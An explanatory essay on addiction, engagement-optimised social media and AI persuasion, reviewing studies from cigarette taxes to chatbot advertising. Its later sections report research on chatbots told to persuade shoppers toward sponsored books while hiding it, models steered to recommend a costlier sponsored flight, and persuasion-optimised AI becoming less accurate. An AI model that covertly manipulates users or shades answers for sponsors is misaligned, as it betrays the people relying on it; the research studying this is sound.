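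The tax payments matter more if the government keeps the money, especially for poor smokers. If smokers buy 100 packs at $5 each, a 50-cent tax raises the price by 10 per cent. Becker and Murphy cite estimates which imply that this would eventually cut their smoking by about 6 per cent, to 94 packs. With β = 0.9, each of the six packs they give up had been costing them nearly $3 more than it was worth, so they gain about $17 but pay $47 in tax on the rest. With a stronger bias of β = 0.7, which some of the research that Gruber and Kőszegi cite would support, they gain about $53, slightly more than they pay in tax.

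A cigarette tax may make poor smokers better or worse off, and the amount of tax they pay is not enough to tell which. Gruber and Kőszegi argue in later work that the standard method for working out who bears a tax is invalid for smokers with self-control problems. Chaloupka (1990) found in *Rational Addictive Behavior and Cigarette Smoking* that younger and less educated smokers behaved much more short-sightedly than others, and that more addicted smokers responded more to prices in the long run. If so, the people who can least afford the tax may also gain the most from smoking less. Returning the revenue to poorer households would make the case for the tax much stronger.

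A more basic problem in the cue model is that a tax cannot prevent a purchase the buyer makes regardless of price. Suppose a craving drives someone to smoke a cigarette that gives her pleasure worth 6 and does her later harm worth 10. Without a tax she loses 4. With a tax of 5 she still smokes it and loses 9. The tax mainly discourages the cigarettes she chooses in the cold mode, which are the ones most likely to be worth it. It also takes the most money from people who were unlucky enough to become addicted, whereas a good insurance scheme would compensate them. For these reasons Bernheim and Rangel think taxes on addictive products can do harm in some circumstances. They put more weight on removing cues, for instance by limiting advertising, and on helping people control themselves without forcing a choice on them.

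### Gambling

Gambling involves no drug, so Bernheim and Rangel's account of how chemicals distort learning does not directly apply to it. They note that researchers disagree about whether activities such as shopping can be clinically addictive. Becker and Murphy, however, define addiction by behaviour and include gambling.

Another explanation is that gambling pays out unpredictably. The New World's *Everyone is addicted to everything*, an opinion piece by a campaigner against addictive products, cites the psychologist B. F. Skinner's finding that random rewards motivate more strongly than predictable ones. A worker whose wages stop arriving soon notices and leaves, but a slot-machine player who has lost twenty times in a row has no clear signal to stop, because long losing runs are part of the game.

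A person who plays a gambling machine finds it hard to see what she is paying. If the machine keeps an average of 8 cents of every dollar staked and she plays ten one-dollar games a minute, she loses about $48 an hour. The machine doesn't display this price, and a few wins may hide it for most of an evening. If she plays for half an hour as planned, she loses $24 on average. If one more game always looks worth it and she stays for three hours, she loses $144 on average. A designer can raise the hourly cost by making each game shorter, without changing the odds or the stake.

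A corrective tax is less useful when the price is hidden than it is for cigarettes. If a tax leads the owner to keep 10 cents of every dollar instead of 8, few players will notice, and those who play for three hours will lose $180. A loss limit that the player sets in advance works even if she doesn't notice the price, and it still holds during a craving, when a tax would have no effect.

Such limits are expensive for the seller if most of the money comes from a few customers. Suppose that a betting company has 100 customers:

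| Customers | Monthly loss each | Revenue | Revenue with a $100 limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | $10 | $800 | $800 |
| 15 | $100 | $1,500 | $1,500 |
| 5 | $1,000 | $5,000 | $500 |
| **All 100** | | **$7,300** | **$2,800** |

The limit doesn't affect 95 of the customers, but it cuts the company's revenue by over 60 per cent. Such a company depends on the five heaviest losers, even if nearly all its customers gamble moderately and enjoy it.

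Becker and Murphy's model predicts that consumption of any strongly addictive product will be concentrated among heavy users, because people tend towards either abstinence or heavy use. Cigarettes fit this prediction. Gruber and Kőszegi report that 23 per cent of American adults smoked between 1989 and 1996, and that smokers averaged almost a pack a day. But concentration alone is not evidence of harm. A few enthusiasts probably buy most opera tickets, and a rich gambler may lose $1,000 a month as happily as someone else spends it on golf. To show harm, we would need to know whether the gamblers who lose the most can afford it, and whether they have tried to stop.

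Household finances can help show whether gamblers choose well. If they do, money for betting should come mainly from what they would have spent on other entertainment. If they are present-biased, more of it should come from savings, unpaid bills and new debt, because the consequences come later. Researchers can compare households in American states that legalise online sports betting with similar households in states that have not. Rising debt alone would not show that gamblers chose badly, since some people borrow for pleasures they think are worth the interest, but missed payments and bankruptcies would be difficult to explain as part of a sensible plan.

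Betting on a phone also removes one of the main defences in the cue model, which is avoiding the cue. Someone who can't resist a casino can take another route home, and a drinker can keep out of bars. A gambler who bets on her phone carries it everywhere for other reasons, so it can show her an offer at any hour.

### Whether the addicted customer consents

On Becker and Murphy's view, an informed addict's consent is as good as anyone's. A present-biased customer also consents to each purchase, and she is competent and knows what she is getting. By Feinberg's sliding standard, her consent is probably enough for one packet of cigarettes or one evening's betting. It is less clearly enough for a habit that will take years off her life or make her lose her home, particularly if she began as a teenager who did not understand the risk. Consent is weakest when a craving drives the purchase, because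 the customer would refuse if she could act on her own preferences.

A shopkeeper selling cigarettes usually cannot tell which of these customers is in front of him. An online betting company has much better evidence, because it can see when a customer raises her stakes after losing, plays through the night, or has closed her account twice and come back. If it sends her a free bet the week after she closes the account again, it is using a cue to tempt her to reverse a decision that she made with a clear head and told the company about. She has a stronger complaint than the tired buyer of the kitchen machine, who never told the seller she wanted to be left alone.

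## How digital products are designed to hold attention

Betting companies and social media companies both earn more when people use their products for longer, although social media companies charge their users nothing. *Attention Capitalism* (Newman, 2026) reports that Meta and X get about 90 per cent of their revenue from selling users' attention to advertisers. Someone who scrolls for twice as long sees roughly twice as many adverts. These companies therefore have a strong reason to practise engagement optimisation, which means designing or training a system to maximise measured use, such as time spent or return visits. Whether this harms users depends on whether they want to spend the extra time.

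### From a notification to the next video

Suppose a woman is cooking when her phone buzzes because a friend has commented on her photograph. The notification is a cue, as a bar can be for someone who used to smoke there, and it gets her to open an app she had not been thinking about. She reads the comment in ten seconds. But below it is an endless feed where a new video starts whenever one finishes, so she keeps watching unless she decides to stop.

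Most of the videos are mildly interesting, and now and then one delights her. She can't tell which kind is next without watching it. A run of dull videos therefore gives her no clear signal to stop, just as a run of losses gives none to a slot-machine player.

A ranking system, the software that decides which posts she sees first, records her responses and uses them to predict what will hold her attention next. If she watches three cake-decorating videos to the end, she will see more of them. In April 2023, Twitter (now X) predicted ten kinds of response to each tweet, such as whether a user would reply to it or linger on it for at least two minutes (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*). Companies also test the app itself by giving different versions to randomly chosen groups and comparing how much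 each group uses it.

Every part of this loop can also help her. The notification might bring urgent news, automatic play is convenient while she is cooking, and good ranking means she sees fewer posts that bore her. A company that measures only her time on the app can't tell whether it is helping her or weakening her resolve to stop.

### Why longer sessions can be worse for users

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, study a platform that wants only to make its users happy but has to judge their happiness by how long they stay. They compare the platform to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of crisps. The guest may want more, or may hope the host will move the bowl away.

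In their model, a user has an impulsive side, which reacts to the post in front of her, and a reflective side, which thinks ahead. Only the reflective side's benefits count towards her welfare. Four quantities determine how a session goes:

- v is the average value of a post to her while she is still interested;
- W is the value of what she could otherwise do in the time a post takes;
- q is the chance, after each post, that she still wants another;
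- p is the chance that a post appeals to her impulsive side, so that she moves on to the next one without deciding to.

On average she wants 1/(1 − q) posts and gains v − W from each. Once she has had enough, she would like to leave, but impulse carries her through another p/(1 − p) posts, each of which costs her W. So:

Expected gain = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Expected posts seen = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

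Her reflective side foresees the total and stays away if it would be negative. The table shows the results for v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.9, values at which she wants ten posts.

| Pull on her impulsive side (p) | Unwanted posts | Posts seen | Her gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.95 | would be 19 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

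The platform can observe only the number of posts she sees. As it chooses posts with a stronger pull, her use rises steadily to a peak of 20 posts, where her gain is zero, and then she suddenly quits. If the platform had instead found posts that kept her interested for longer (q = 0.95), with no pull on her impulsive side, she would also see 20 posts but would gain 20. Session length therefore can't show which change the platform has made.

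Appealing to impulse isn't always bad for her. Suppose posts with a stronger pull are also more valuable, so that v = 2 + p. Her gain then peaks at 14.7, when the pull keeps her for about 12 posts. But a platform that pursued longer sessions would keep increasing the pull until she saw almost 30 posts and gained nothing.

The model assumes that a user predicts her own behaviour correctly, which limits the harm because she quits before the product leaves her worse off on average. A user who expects to stop after ten posts but stops after thirty may keep coming back even though the product leaves her worse off. The model also leaves out profit. A company that sells adverts has less reason to shorten sessions, even if it discovers that users would prefer shorter ones.

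### What Twitter users said they wanted

Milli and colleagues tested whether engagement ranking gives people what they say they want. In February 2023, they recruited 806 American Twitter users. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. A browser extension hid the ranked tweets during collection. Users then saw all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

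Users rated the ranked tweets slightly higher overall than the recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the ratings vary), but they rated the ranked political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the ranking than without it. So the ranking did more to increase use than to give people what they said they wanted.

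Anger may be one reason. The ranked tweets expressed more anger than the recent ones (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility to the other political side (by 0.24). They also made readers angrier, though slightly happier too. An infuriating tweet can hold someone's attention or provoke a reply, and the ranking system counts both as engagement.

Milli and colleagues also re-ranked each person's tweets by what that person said they wanted to see. This reduced anger and partisanship, but mostly by removing tweets from the other political side and tweets hostile to the reader's own side. The tweets shown were about as hostile to the other side as before. Asking people what they want may therefore serve each user better while narrowing what all of them read. The result is tentative because there were only about 20 tweets per person to choose from. The participants were also younger and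 more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general, and the study measured what they would have seen at one moment rather than the effects of months of use.

### Four weeks without Facebook

A survey can show that users dislike some posts, but not whether they would be better off without the platform. To find out, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid people to leave Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections (*The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, 2020). They recruited people who used Facebook for at least 15 minutes a day and were willing to deactivate their accounts (*What if you unfriended Facebook*, Stanford Magazine). They asked 2,844 users how much money they would need to leave, then randomly chose some of them to do so (early version of the study, 2019).

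People who left Facebook for the experiment spent more time offline rather than simply moving to other social networks. Some watched television alone, and others spent time with family and friends. They reported feeling better and became less politically polarised, but they knew less about the news. After the experiment ended, they used Facebook less than the people who had stayed on it.

Chicago Policy Review's *Are We Better Off with Less Social Media* reports that four weeks away from Facebook also reduced the price users wanted for leaving again by 14 per cent, for example from $100 to $86. Users may have overestimated how much they would miss Facebook, or their habit may have weakened. Either way, the price partly reflects their recent use, so it probably overstates how much Facebook benefits them. But most of the price remained after a month away, which suggests that habit was not their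 only reason for using Facebook. The participants also knew that they had left Facebook and may have expected to feel better, which could have affected their answers.

### How much use people would rather avoid

*Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) describes a 2020 experiment that separated habit from poor self-control. In the experiment, 1,933 American adults installed an Android app that measured their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

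To measure habit, the researchers offered a randomly chosen group $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. The group cut their use by 56 minutes a day, or 39 per cent. Six weeks after the payments ended, they were still using these apps for 12 minutes a day less than the control group. Using less now therefore makes people want less later, as in Becker and Murphy's model, where demand depends on the stock of past use. Habit formation alone does not show harm, since someone who practises the piano also develops a taste for it.

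To measure self-control, the researchers let another randomly chosen group set daily time limits on each app, which took effect the next day. The limits were optional, but 89 per cent of the group used them, and the group's use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent, over twelve weeks. On average, people would pay $4.20 to keep the limits for three more weeks. Far fewer of the Filipino smokers took up the savings contract, but that contract put their money at risk, and a phone limit doesn't. The researchers also guided people through setting the limits, and they expect the effect would have been smaller if they had only offered them.

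Allcott and colleagues combine these results in an economic model and estimate that people would use these apps 31 per cent less, or 48 minutes a day, if they had no self-control problems. This estimate depends on the model's assumptions, since the limits that people actually set reduced use by only about half as much. It also includes some ordinary web browsing. Self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22 per cent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 per cent.

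The researchers estimate that excess use cost each person only $4.62 over three weeks, or about 27 cents for each of the roughly 17 excess hours. Presumably many of those hours were only slightly worse than whatever the person would have done instead. For all American users, the cost is about $20 billion a year. But estimates of how much users benefit from a single platform range from $50 billion to over $300 billion a year, so people can spend too long on social media and still gain from it overall.

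The experiment took place early in the pandemic, before short videos became so widespread, and included nobody under 18. Its estimate could therefore be too high or too low for users today. When the researchers weighted the sample to resemble the American population, the estimated effect of self-control problems increased.

### Paying for everyone to leave

Estimates of a platform's value usually assume that other people will keep using it. But a student whose friends make their evening plans on Instagram may miss out if she leaves. Her fear of this raises the amount she would need to be paid to quit, even though she might be happier if nobody used it.

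In *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) report an experiment with more than 1,000 American college students that separates these possibilities. They first asked students how much money they would need to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else stayed. They then asked how much students would need if the other participants at their university also received an offer to leave. Finally, they asked how much each student would pay, or need to be paid, for all participants at the university, including that student, to deactivate their accounts.

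| Answers from current users | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment needed to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Average payment needed if the others also had an offer to leave | $39 | $37 |
| Average amount they would pay for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |
| Share who would rather everyone left | 60% | 46% |

The TikTok averages show how a product can have willing users and still make them worse off. If a student's answers match the averages, and her welfare is set at $0 when nobody at her university uses TikTok, then it is −$24 when everyone does, including her. If only she left, it would fall by another $55, to −$79. So she is right to stay while everyone else does. Someone who knew only that she had refused $50 to leave would wrongly conclude that TikTok was good for her.

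She may be making no mistake. In the models of Gabaix and Laibson or Gruber and Kőszegi, better information or more self-control would protect her. Neither would help here, because she needs the other students to leave with her and can't arrange that alone.

The students had a reason to answer truthfully, because the researchers had told them their answers could decide which offers they received. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, explains that the mass deactivation would go ahead at a university if two thirds of its students signed up. Students asked about Instagram thought on average that there was about a 45 per cent chance of this, and those who thought it more likely valued the platform's existence even less. To check whether their questions made any product look bad, the researchers also asked about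 map apps. Only 5 per cent of students said they would prefer a world without them.

The shares in the table are less certain than the general pattern. When the researchers asked TikTok users directly, only 33 per cent said they would prefer to live in a world without it, far fewer than the 60 per cent who would pay for everyone to leave. For Instagram, 57 per cent preferred a world without it, which was more than the share who would pay for everyone to leave. Perhaps some TikTok users would welcome a month's break with their friends but not want to lose the app for good. College students may also depend more on a shared social life than older users do.

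Students who did not use TikTok were worse off too, and 83 per cent of them would pay something for the others to leave it. Consent can't justify this loss, because they never agreed to it. Still, like the owner of the older bakery, they may have suffered a setback without being wronged, since other students have no duty to stay off TikTok for their sake.

A company is more blameworthy if it deliberately makes staying away unpleasant. Bursztyn and colleagues mention that Apple's messaging service shows texts from other phones in green instead of blue, which has led some iPhone owners to look down on people without one. A social media company could do something similar by repeatedly telling a woman who has left how many of her friends are talking without her. That would raise the amount she would have to be paid to stay away, without making the platform any better.

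### Whether heavy use is an addiction

Donaldson (2026), in *How do social media platforms trap users in networks*, presents the student experiment as evidence that people stay because leaving is worse, not because they are addicted. Among users who wanted everyone to leave, fear of missing out was the most common reason for staying, and 40 per cent on TikTok and 76 per cent on Instagram gave it as their main reason. But some gave addiction as their reason, and the two can reinforce each other. If one student stays online late because she can't stop, her friends have more reason to be there too, and they may form habits of their own.

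Psychiatrists and economists mean different things by "addiction". The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual recognises gambling disorder but has no diagnosis of social media addiction. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song use an economic definition, which requires only that using a product builds a habit and that people struggle to keep to their own plans for using it. Their experiment found both. By that definition, someone who regularly scrolls for half an hour longer than she meant to is somewhat addicted, even though a doctor would not treat her for addiction.

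Those who doubt that the harm is serious can point to the small average effects on wellbeing. Leaving Facebook for four weeks in 2018 improved an overall measure of wellbeing by 0.09 standard deviations, roughly enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to just above the 53rd. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Wittenbrink, 2025) compared people who left for six weeks before the 2020 election with people who left for only the first of those weeks. The longer break improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram.

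These averages are strong evidence against the idea that social media makes most adults miserable, but weaker evidence about its effect on the heaviest users. If one person in ten improved by 0.9 standard deviations and nobody else changed, the average improvement would also be 0.09. An experiment in which a few people leave social media also cannot show what would happen if their friends left too. Even a modest benefit may be worthwhile. According to the 2026 paper on digital addiction, an improvement of 0.09 is roughly 25 to 40 per cent of the effect of psychological treatments such as self-help therapy.

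People may also be too quick to describe themselves as addicted. In the 2020 experiment, 84 per cent of participants often or always showed at least one sign of moderate addiction, such as checking their phone as soon as they woke up. Yet about 42 per cent expressed no wish to change how long they spent on it, so at least a quarter showed a sign of addiction while being content with their use. Some may have been in denial, but others probably check their phone on waking because it is their alarm clock. Participants also erred in the other direction, consistently underestimating how much they would use the apps in future. Self-descriptions are therefore weaker evidence than the limits people choose and whether they keep to their plans.

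A different objection is that nobody can separate a platform's design from what people post on it. Mike Masnick makes this case in Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026), written after a California jury found Meta and YouTube liable for addictive design in March 2026. He imagines an Instagram on which every video shows paint drying. He argues that nobody would become addicted to it, even with the same endless scroll, autoplay and notifications, so these features matter only because of the content they deliver.

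The example shows that the features are not enough on their own to cause harm, but they may still add to it. A slot machine that never paid out would bore everyone, but among machines that do pay out, faster ones take more money per hour. Kleinberg and colleagues agree with Masnick that design and content cannot be separated, because automatic play has different effects on different kinds of post. In their model, a company therefore has to examine how the two work together. To measure what automatic play adds, it could show the same videos to two randomly chosen groups and turn the feature off for one.

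Such a test would still show only whether automatic play increases use. Allcott and colleagues suggest distinguishing addictive features from merely engaging ones by whether users would choose in advance to do without them. A platform could ask people on Sunday whether they want automatic play for the coming week. If most say yes and then watch more, the feature is probably giving them something they want. If they say no and the company turns it on anyway, it has ignored a decision they made while thinking clearly, as the betting company did with its free bet.

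## How far AI increases the power to persuade and sell

An endless feed can keep someone watching, but a chatbot can also reply when she says she has had enough, and answer her objections one by one, as a salesman would. AI could help sellers in four ways: by arguing better than people do, by fitting the argument to each customer, by making conversations cheaper, and by changing minds for longer. Most of the measurements come from studies of political persuasion, but a few experiments have tested AI in selling.

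### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on political opinions and one on giving to charity. In the political experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers did not tell them whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

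The 56 human debaters, who included four world champions, competed for a top prize of £1,000. They chose the policies themselves and did about eight hours of paid research. Later, 43 of them returned for about eight hours of coaching with a tool that showed them what the AI would have said in their place. The table shows how far each group moved people's opinions, compared with a non-political chat.

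| Persuader | Average shift (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| The best of 1,154 people in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Champion debaters | 8.3 |
| Champion debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The AI wrote 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Its advantage therefore seems to come from how much it says. At full speed it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 when the researchers slowed it down.

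In the charity experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Before deciding, they talked to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. The canvassers raised the average gift by about 7p, and the AI by 21p, compared with an unrelated chat.

This is closer to selling, because people gave up money. But they gave up pennies the researchers had just given them, and the kitchen-machine buyer might be harder to persuade with $300 of her own at stake. The participants had also chosen to take part in paid studies and talked to strangers. A salesman who meets customers in person, or a friend whose advice people already trust, might do better against AI.

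### More persuasive but less accurate

An earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), compared several possible sources of AI's persuasive power. In it, 19 AI models discussed 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 British adults.

| Change | Extra shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
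| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Sending the most promising of at least 12 draft replies | 2.3 for freely available models, 0.6 for leading companies' models |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Information about the person | 0.4 |

The researchers trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much each draft reply would change the person's mind, then used it to choose among the drafts. With this help, a small, freely available model shifted opinions by about 9 points instead of about 6, which matched a version of GPT-4o, a much larger model from OpenAI. A seller who wants a persuasive chatbot may therefore not need the most powerful AI.

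The instructions to use facts worked better than strategies borrowed from psychology, such as appealing to the person's moral values. With them, one version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. But the researchers checked 466,769 of the models' claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

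In the 2026 experiments, people who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to feel that the other party had made things up (correlation 0.05). The total number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. AI that gives a customer many true and relevant claims persuades her rationally and leaves her better informed, but if some are false, she has little chance of checking 37 claims in a quarter of an hour. A shop that adjusts its chatbot only to raise sales could therefore make it less truthful without ever telling it to lie.

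### Fitting the argument to the person

In the 2025 study, giving the models information about the person they were trying to persuade added only 0.4 points on average, and no more than 1 point with any method. Depending on the method, this information included the person's initial opinion, their reasons for it, and facts such as their age and political party.

The evidence that tailoring makes AI more persuasive is mixed. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Matz and colleagues in which AI messages tailored to people's psychological profiles were more persuasive than generic ones, in areas including consumer marketing. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites an experiment in which GPT-4 outperformed human debaters when it had demographic information about the person it was debating, but also large studies in which tailoring added little to a strong generic prompt. In late 2025, *A Meta-Analysis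 of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study that explicitly tested tailoring.

These experiments mostly tailored the wording of the message. A seller can also choose which product to offer, as the platform does in the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, or when to offer it, as the kitchen-machine seller did. The political experiments assigned issues regardless of people's moods or weaknesses, so their small effects do not show that a well-timed offer would fail.

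### The cost of a conversation

Researchers have studied the cost of persuasion less than the skill it takes, although cost may matter more to sellers. In the charity experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues paid the canvassers £140 an hour, so a typical ten-minute conversation cost about £23 in wages and raised about 7p. No charity would raise money at such a loss, and skilled persuaders rarely work on small sales for the same reason.

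Suppose a sales conversation takes 14 minutes and makes a customer five percentage points more likely to buy. A salesman on £12 an hour costs £2.80 per conversation, so hiring him is worthwhile only if each sale brings in at least £56 of profit. If an equally effective AI conversation costs 5p, each sale needs to bring in only £1. Cheap AI could therefore make it worthwhile to use individual sales conversations for products like phone cases, as sellers already do for cars and fitted kitchens.

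Field experiments suggest that AI has begun to increase the power to sell. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) studied a large international shopping site that added AI to seven parts of its business in 2023 and 2024. One addition was a chatbot that answered questions before a purchase. Customers in the comparison group had no live help at that stage, so the chatbot was holding conversations that would not otherwise have taken place.

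### How long the effects last

One month after some of the conversations in the 2025 study, between 36 and 42 per cent of the initial effect remained. The 2026 experiments had the longest follow-up. In September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, 2,782 participants rated the policies again. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. When people from the charity experiment received another £1 after about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it they gave.

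A political campaign needs voters to stay persuaded until election day, but a seller needs a customer to stay persuaded only until she pays. If she signs up for a subscription that renews automatically, a single conversation can bring in months of payments after its effect has worn off. But the seller can lose the sale if the effect fades while the customer can still return the product. It is unclear whether talking to the same chatbot every day would renew the effect or teach people to be wary.

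### Chatbots that steer purchases

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested whether AI could steer shoppers towards sponsored products. They asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to choose one from a catalogue of about 5,500, using either a search page or a chatbot. The researchers had randomly designated a fifth of the books shown as sponsored, so someone choosing blindly would pick a sponsored one about 20 per cent of the time. To measure whether people noticed the steering, they asked them which books the system had favoured. The last column shows the average share of their answers that were right, counting anyone who had noticed nothing as zero.

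| How the reader chose | Picked a sponsored book | Identified the promotion correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books first | 22% | 3% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described all books neutrally | 27% | 4% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61% | 18% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55% | 35% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 41% | 10% |

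Replacing a search page with a chatbot had little effect, but instructing the chatbot to persuade had a large one. The chatbots seldom invented facts. On average, they wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about the others, and they described the other books flatly or with caveats. Readers were most likely to pick a sponsored book when the chatbot played down the alternatives. A chatbot can do this without saying anything false, much as Molly misled Tom with a true remark about Sue's taste in men.

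But the readers may have lost very little. Each catalogue search gave the chatbot the five books that best matched the request, one of them sponsored, so it was usually steering people between similar books. Afterwards they could swap their book for $1, and those who had talked to a persuasive chatbot kept it about as often as everyone else. About two thirds of all participants took the dollar, so few can have cared much about either book. When the researchers explained what the chatbot had been doing, the share who kept the book fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups it had tried to persuade, compared with 1 point in the search group.

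A real seller would sponsor whatever earned him the most. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes a test in which Wu and colleagues gently steered 23 AI models towards a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. Most of the models recommended it. If the flights were otherwise alike, a traveller who took this advice would get nothing for the extra money. Users can protect themselves quite easily, but those who trust the chatbot have no reason to try. A short request, such as asking for a table, made sponsored recommendations 47 times rarer on average in ten freely available models and eliminated them in two from OpenAI.

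The shopping site's results are more reassuring. Its chatbot raised sales by up to 16.3 per cent. Fang and colleagues found no rise in returns or fall in customer ratings across the AI tools for which they had detailed data. Average spending per order hardly changed, and inexperienced customers responded most. The chatbot may have helped people who would otherwise have given up, but inexperienced customers may also be the easiest to persuade. The researchers say they cannot separate the two explanations. One of them worked for the site and two were consultants to it.

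### Whether a warning helps

In the book experiment, the warning and labels reduced the share of people who chose sponsored books by 6 percentage points, which could have been chance. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) found that a warning's content matters. In its experiment, 1,500 British adults discussed a policy with the same persuasive chatbot. Opinions moved by 12.6 points in the group that saw no notice, and by 13.1 points in the group that saw a prominent label saying the content came from AI. A third group also saw the chatbot's actual instructions, including which side to argue for and the order to hide its aim, and their opinions moved by only 6.3 points.

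The label probably failed because 98 to 99 per cent of participants knew they were talking to AI even without it. By contrast, *Selling in the Wild* (2026) cites a 2019 field experiment by Luo and colleagues in which a sales bot sold as much as proficient human staff when customers did not know it was a bot. Telling them before the conversation cut purchases by nearly 80 per cent.

A seller could ask himself whether a tactic would still work if he told the customer what he was doing. The notice that quoted the chatbot's instructions came close to testing this, and about half of the chatbot's effect remained. The warning in the book experiment may have had less effect because it told readers that some books were promoted, but not that the chatbot's arguments were part of the promotion. A shop that showed its chatbot's instructions might get a different result. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point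 out that people may get used to such notices, and that a company could misdescribe its own instructions.

### Advertising in general chatbots

Adverts now appear in chatbots and AI search tools. *Just Ask for a Table* reports that Google began showing them in AI summaries in desktop search in May 2025, and that OpenAI began testing them in ChatGPT in early 2026. The trial reportedly reached a rate of about $100 million a year within six weeks.

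*ChatGPT is rolling out ads*, by AdGuard, which sells ad-blocking software, describes OpenAI's plan to show adverts below ChatGPT's replies when they are relevant to the conversation. Adults in the United States who use the free version or the cheapest subscription see these adverts, which are personalised by default. In *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, OpenAI promises to label the adverts, keep them separate from the answers and not let them influence what ChatGPT says. Users can avoid them by paying for a more expensive subscription or by accepting fewer free messages.

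If OpenAI keeps this promise, its adverts will be more like the sponsored books that the chatbot listed first but described neutrally. Those listings hardly changed what people chose. Microsoft and Google also keep labelled adverts separate from answers, according to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026). But the same paper describes research proposals in which advertisers would bid to influence the wording of the answer. The book experiment suggests that such adverts would be worth far more to a sponsor, so companies have a continuing incentive to sell them.

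Users might not notice adverts in a chatbot's replies. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) tested a chatbot that wove personalised adverts into its replies. *LLMAdBench* (2026) reports that the study's 179 participants often failed to recognise the adverts and sometimes preferred the replies that contained them. Outsiders who can't see a chatbot's instructions and records also find it hard to check whether the company is keeping its promises.

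### How developers test for manipulation

Some AI companies test their models for manipulation before or around release. Google DeepMind has described its method in the most detail. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) studied 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India who made choices about public policy, investments or food supplements. One group read one-sided information cards. A second talked to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal but was told not to deceive anyone. A third talked to the same model, this time told to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear or false urgency.

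In the policy conversations, the model used manipulative tactics in 30.3 per cent of its replies when the researchers asked for them and in 8.8 per cent when they did not. Yet the instructions to manipulate often made no significant difference to what people believed or did. Appeals to fear and guilt were even associated with smaller changes in belief. Counting manipulative phrases is therefore a poor way to measure a chatbot's influence.

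The results also varied by subject, and the AI was most effective on investments, where it made people more willing than the cards did to stake a small bonus on their chosen strategy. On supplements, the manipulative version changed more people's minds about which product was better, but it did not significantly change how many gave up part of their bonus to try one. A company that tested its model only on supplements would have underestimated its influence on investment decisions.

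Google DeepMind reported early results from these tests under its Frontier Safety Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. The framework covers harmful manipulation and sets capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which the company considers stronger safeguards. The experiments are useful evidence for deciding whether safeguards should be strengthened, but they are not enough on their own. They measure how far a chatbot outperforms information cards, and its advantage may be partly that a conversation explains an investment better than a card does. The researchers also used invented funds and supplements, because they could not ethically cause real harm.

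### From a changed answer to a harmful purchase

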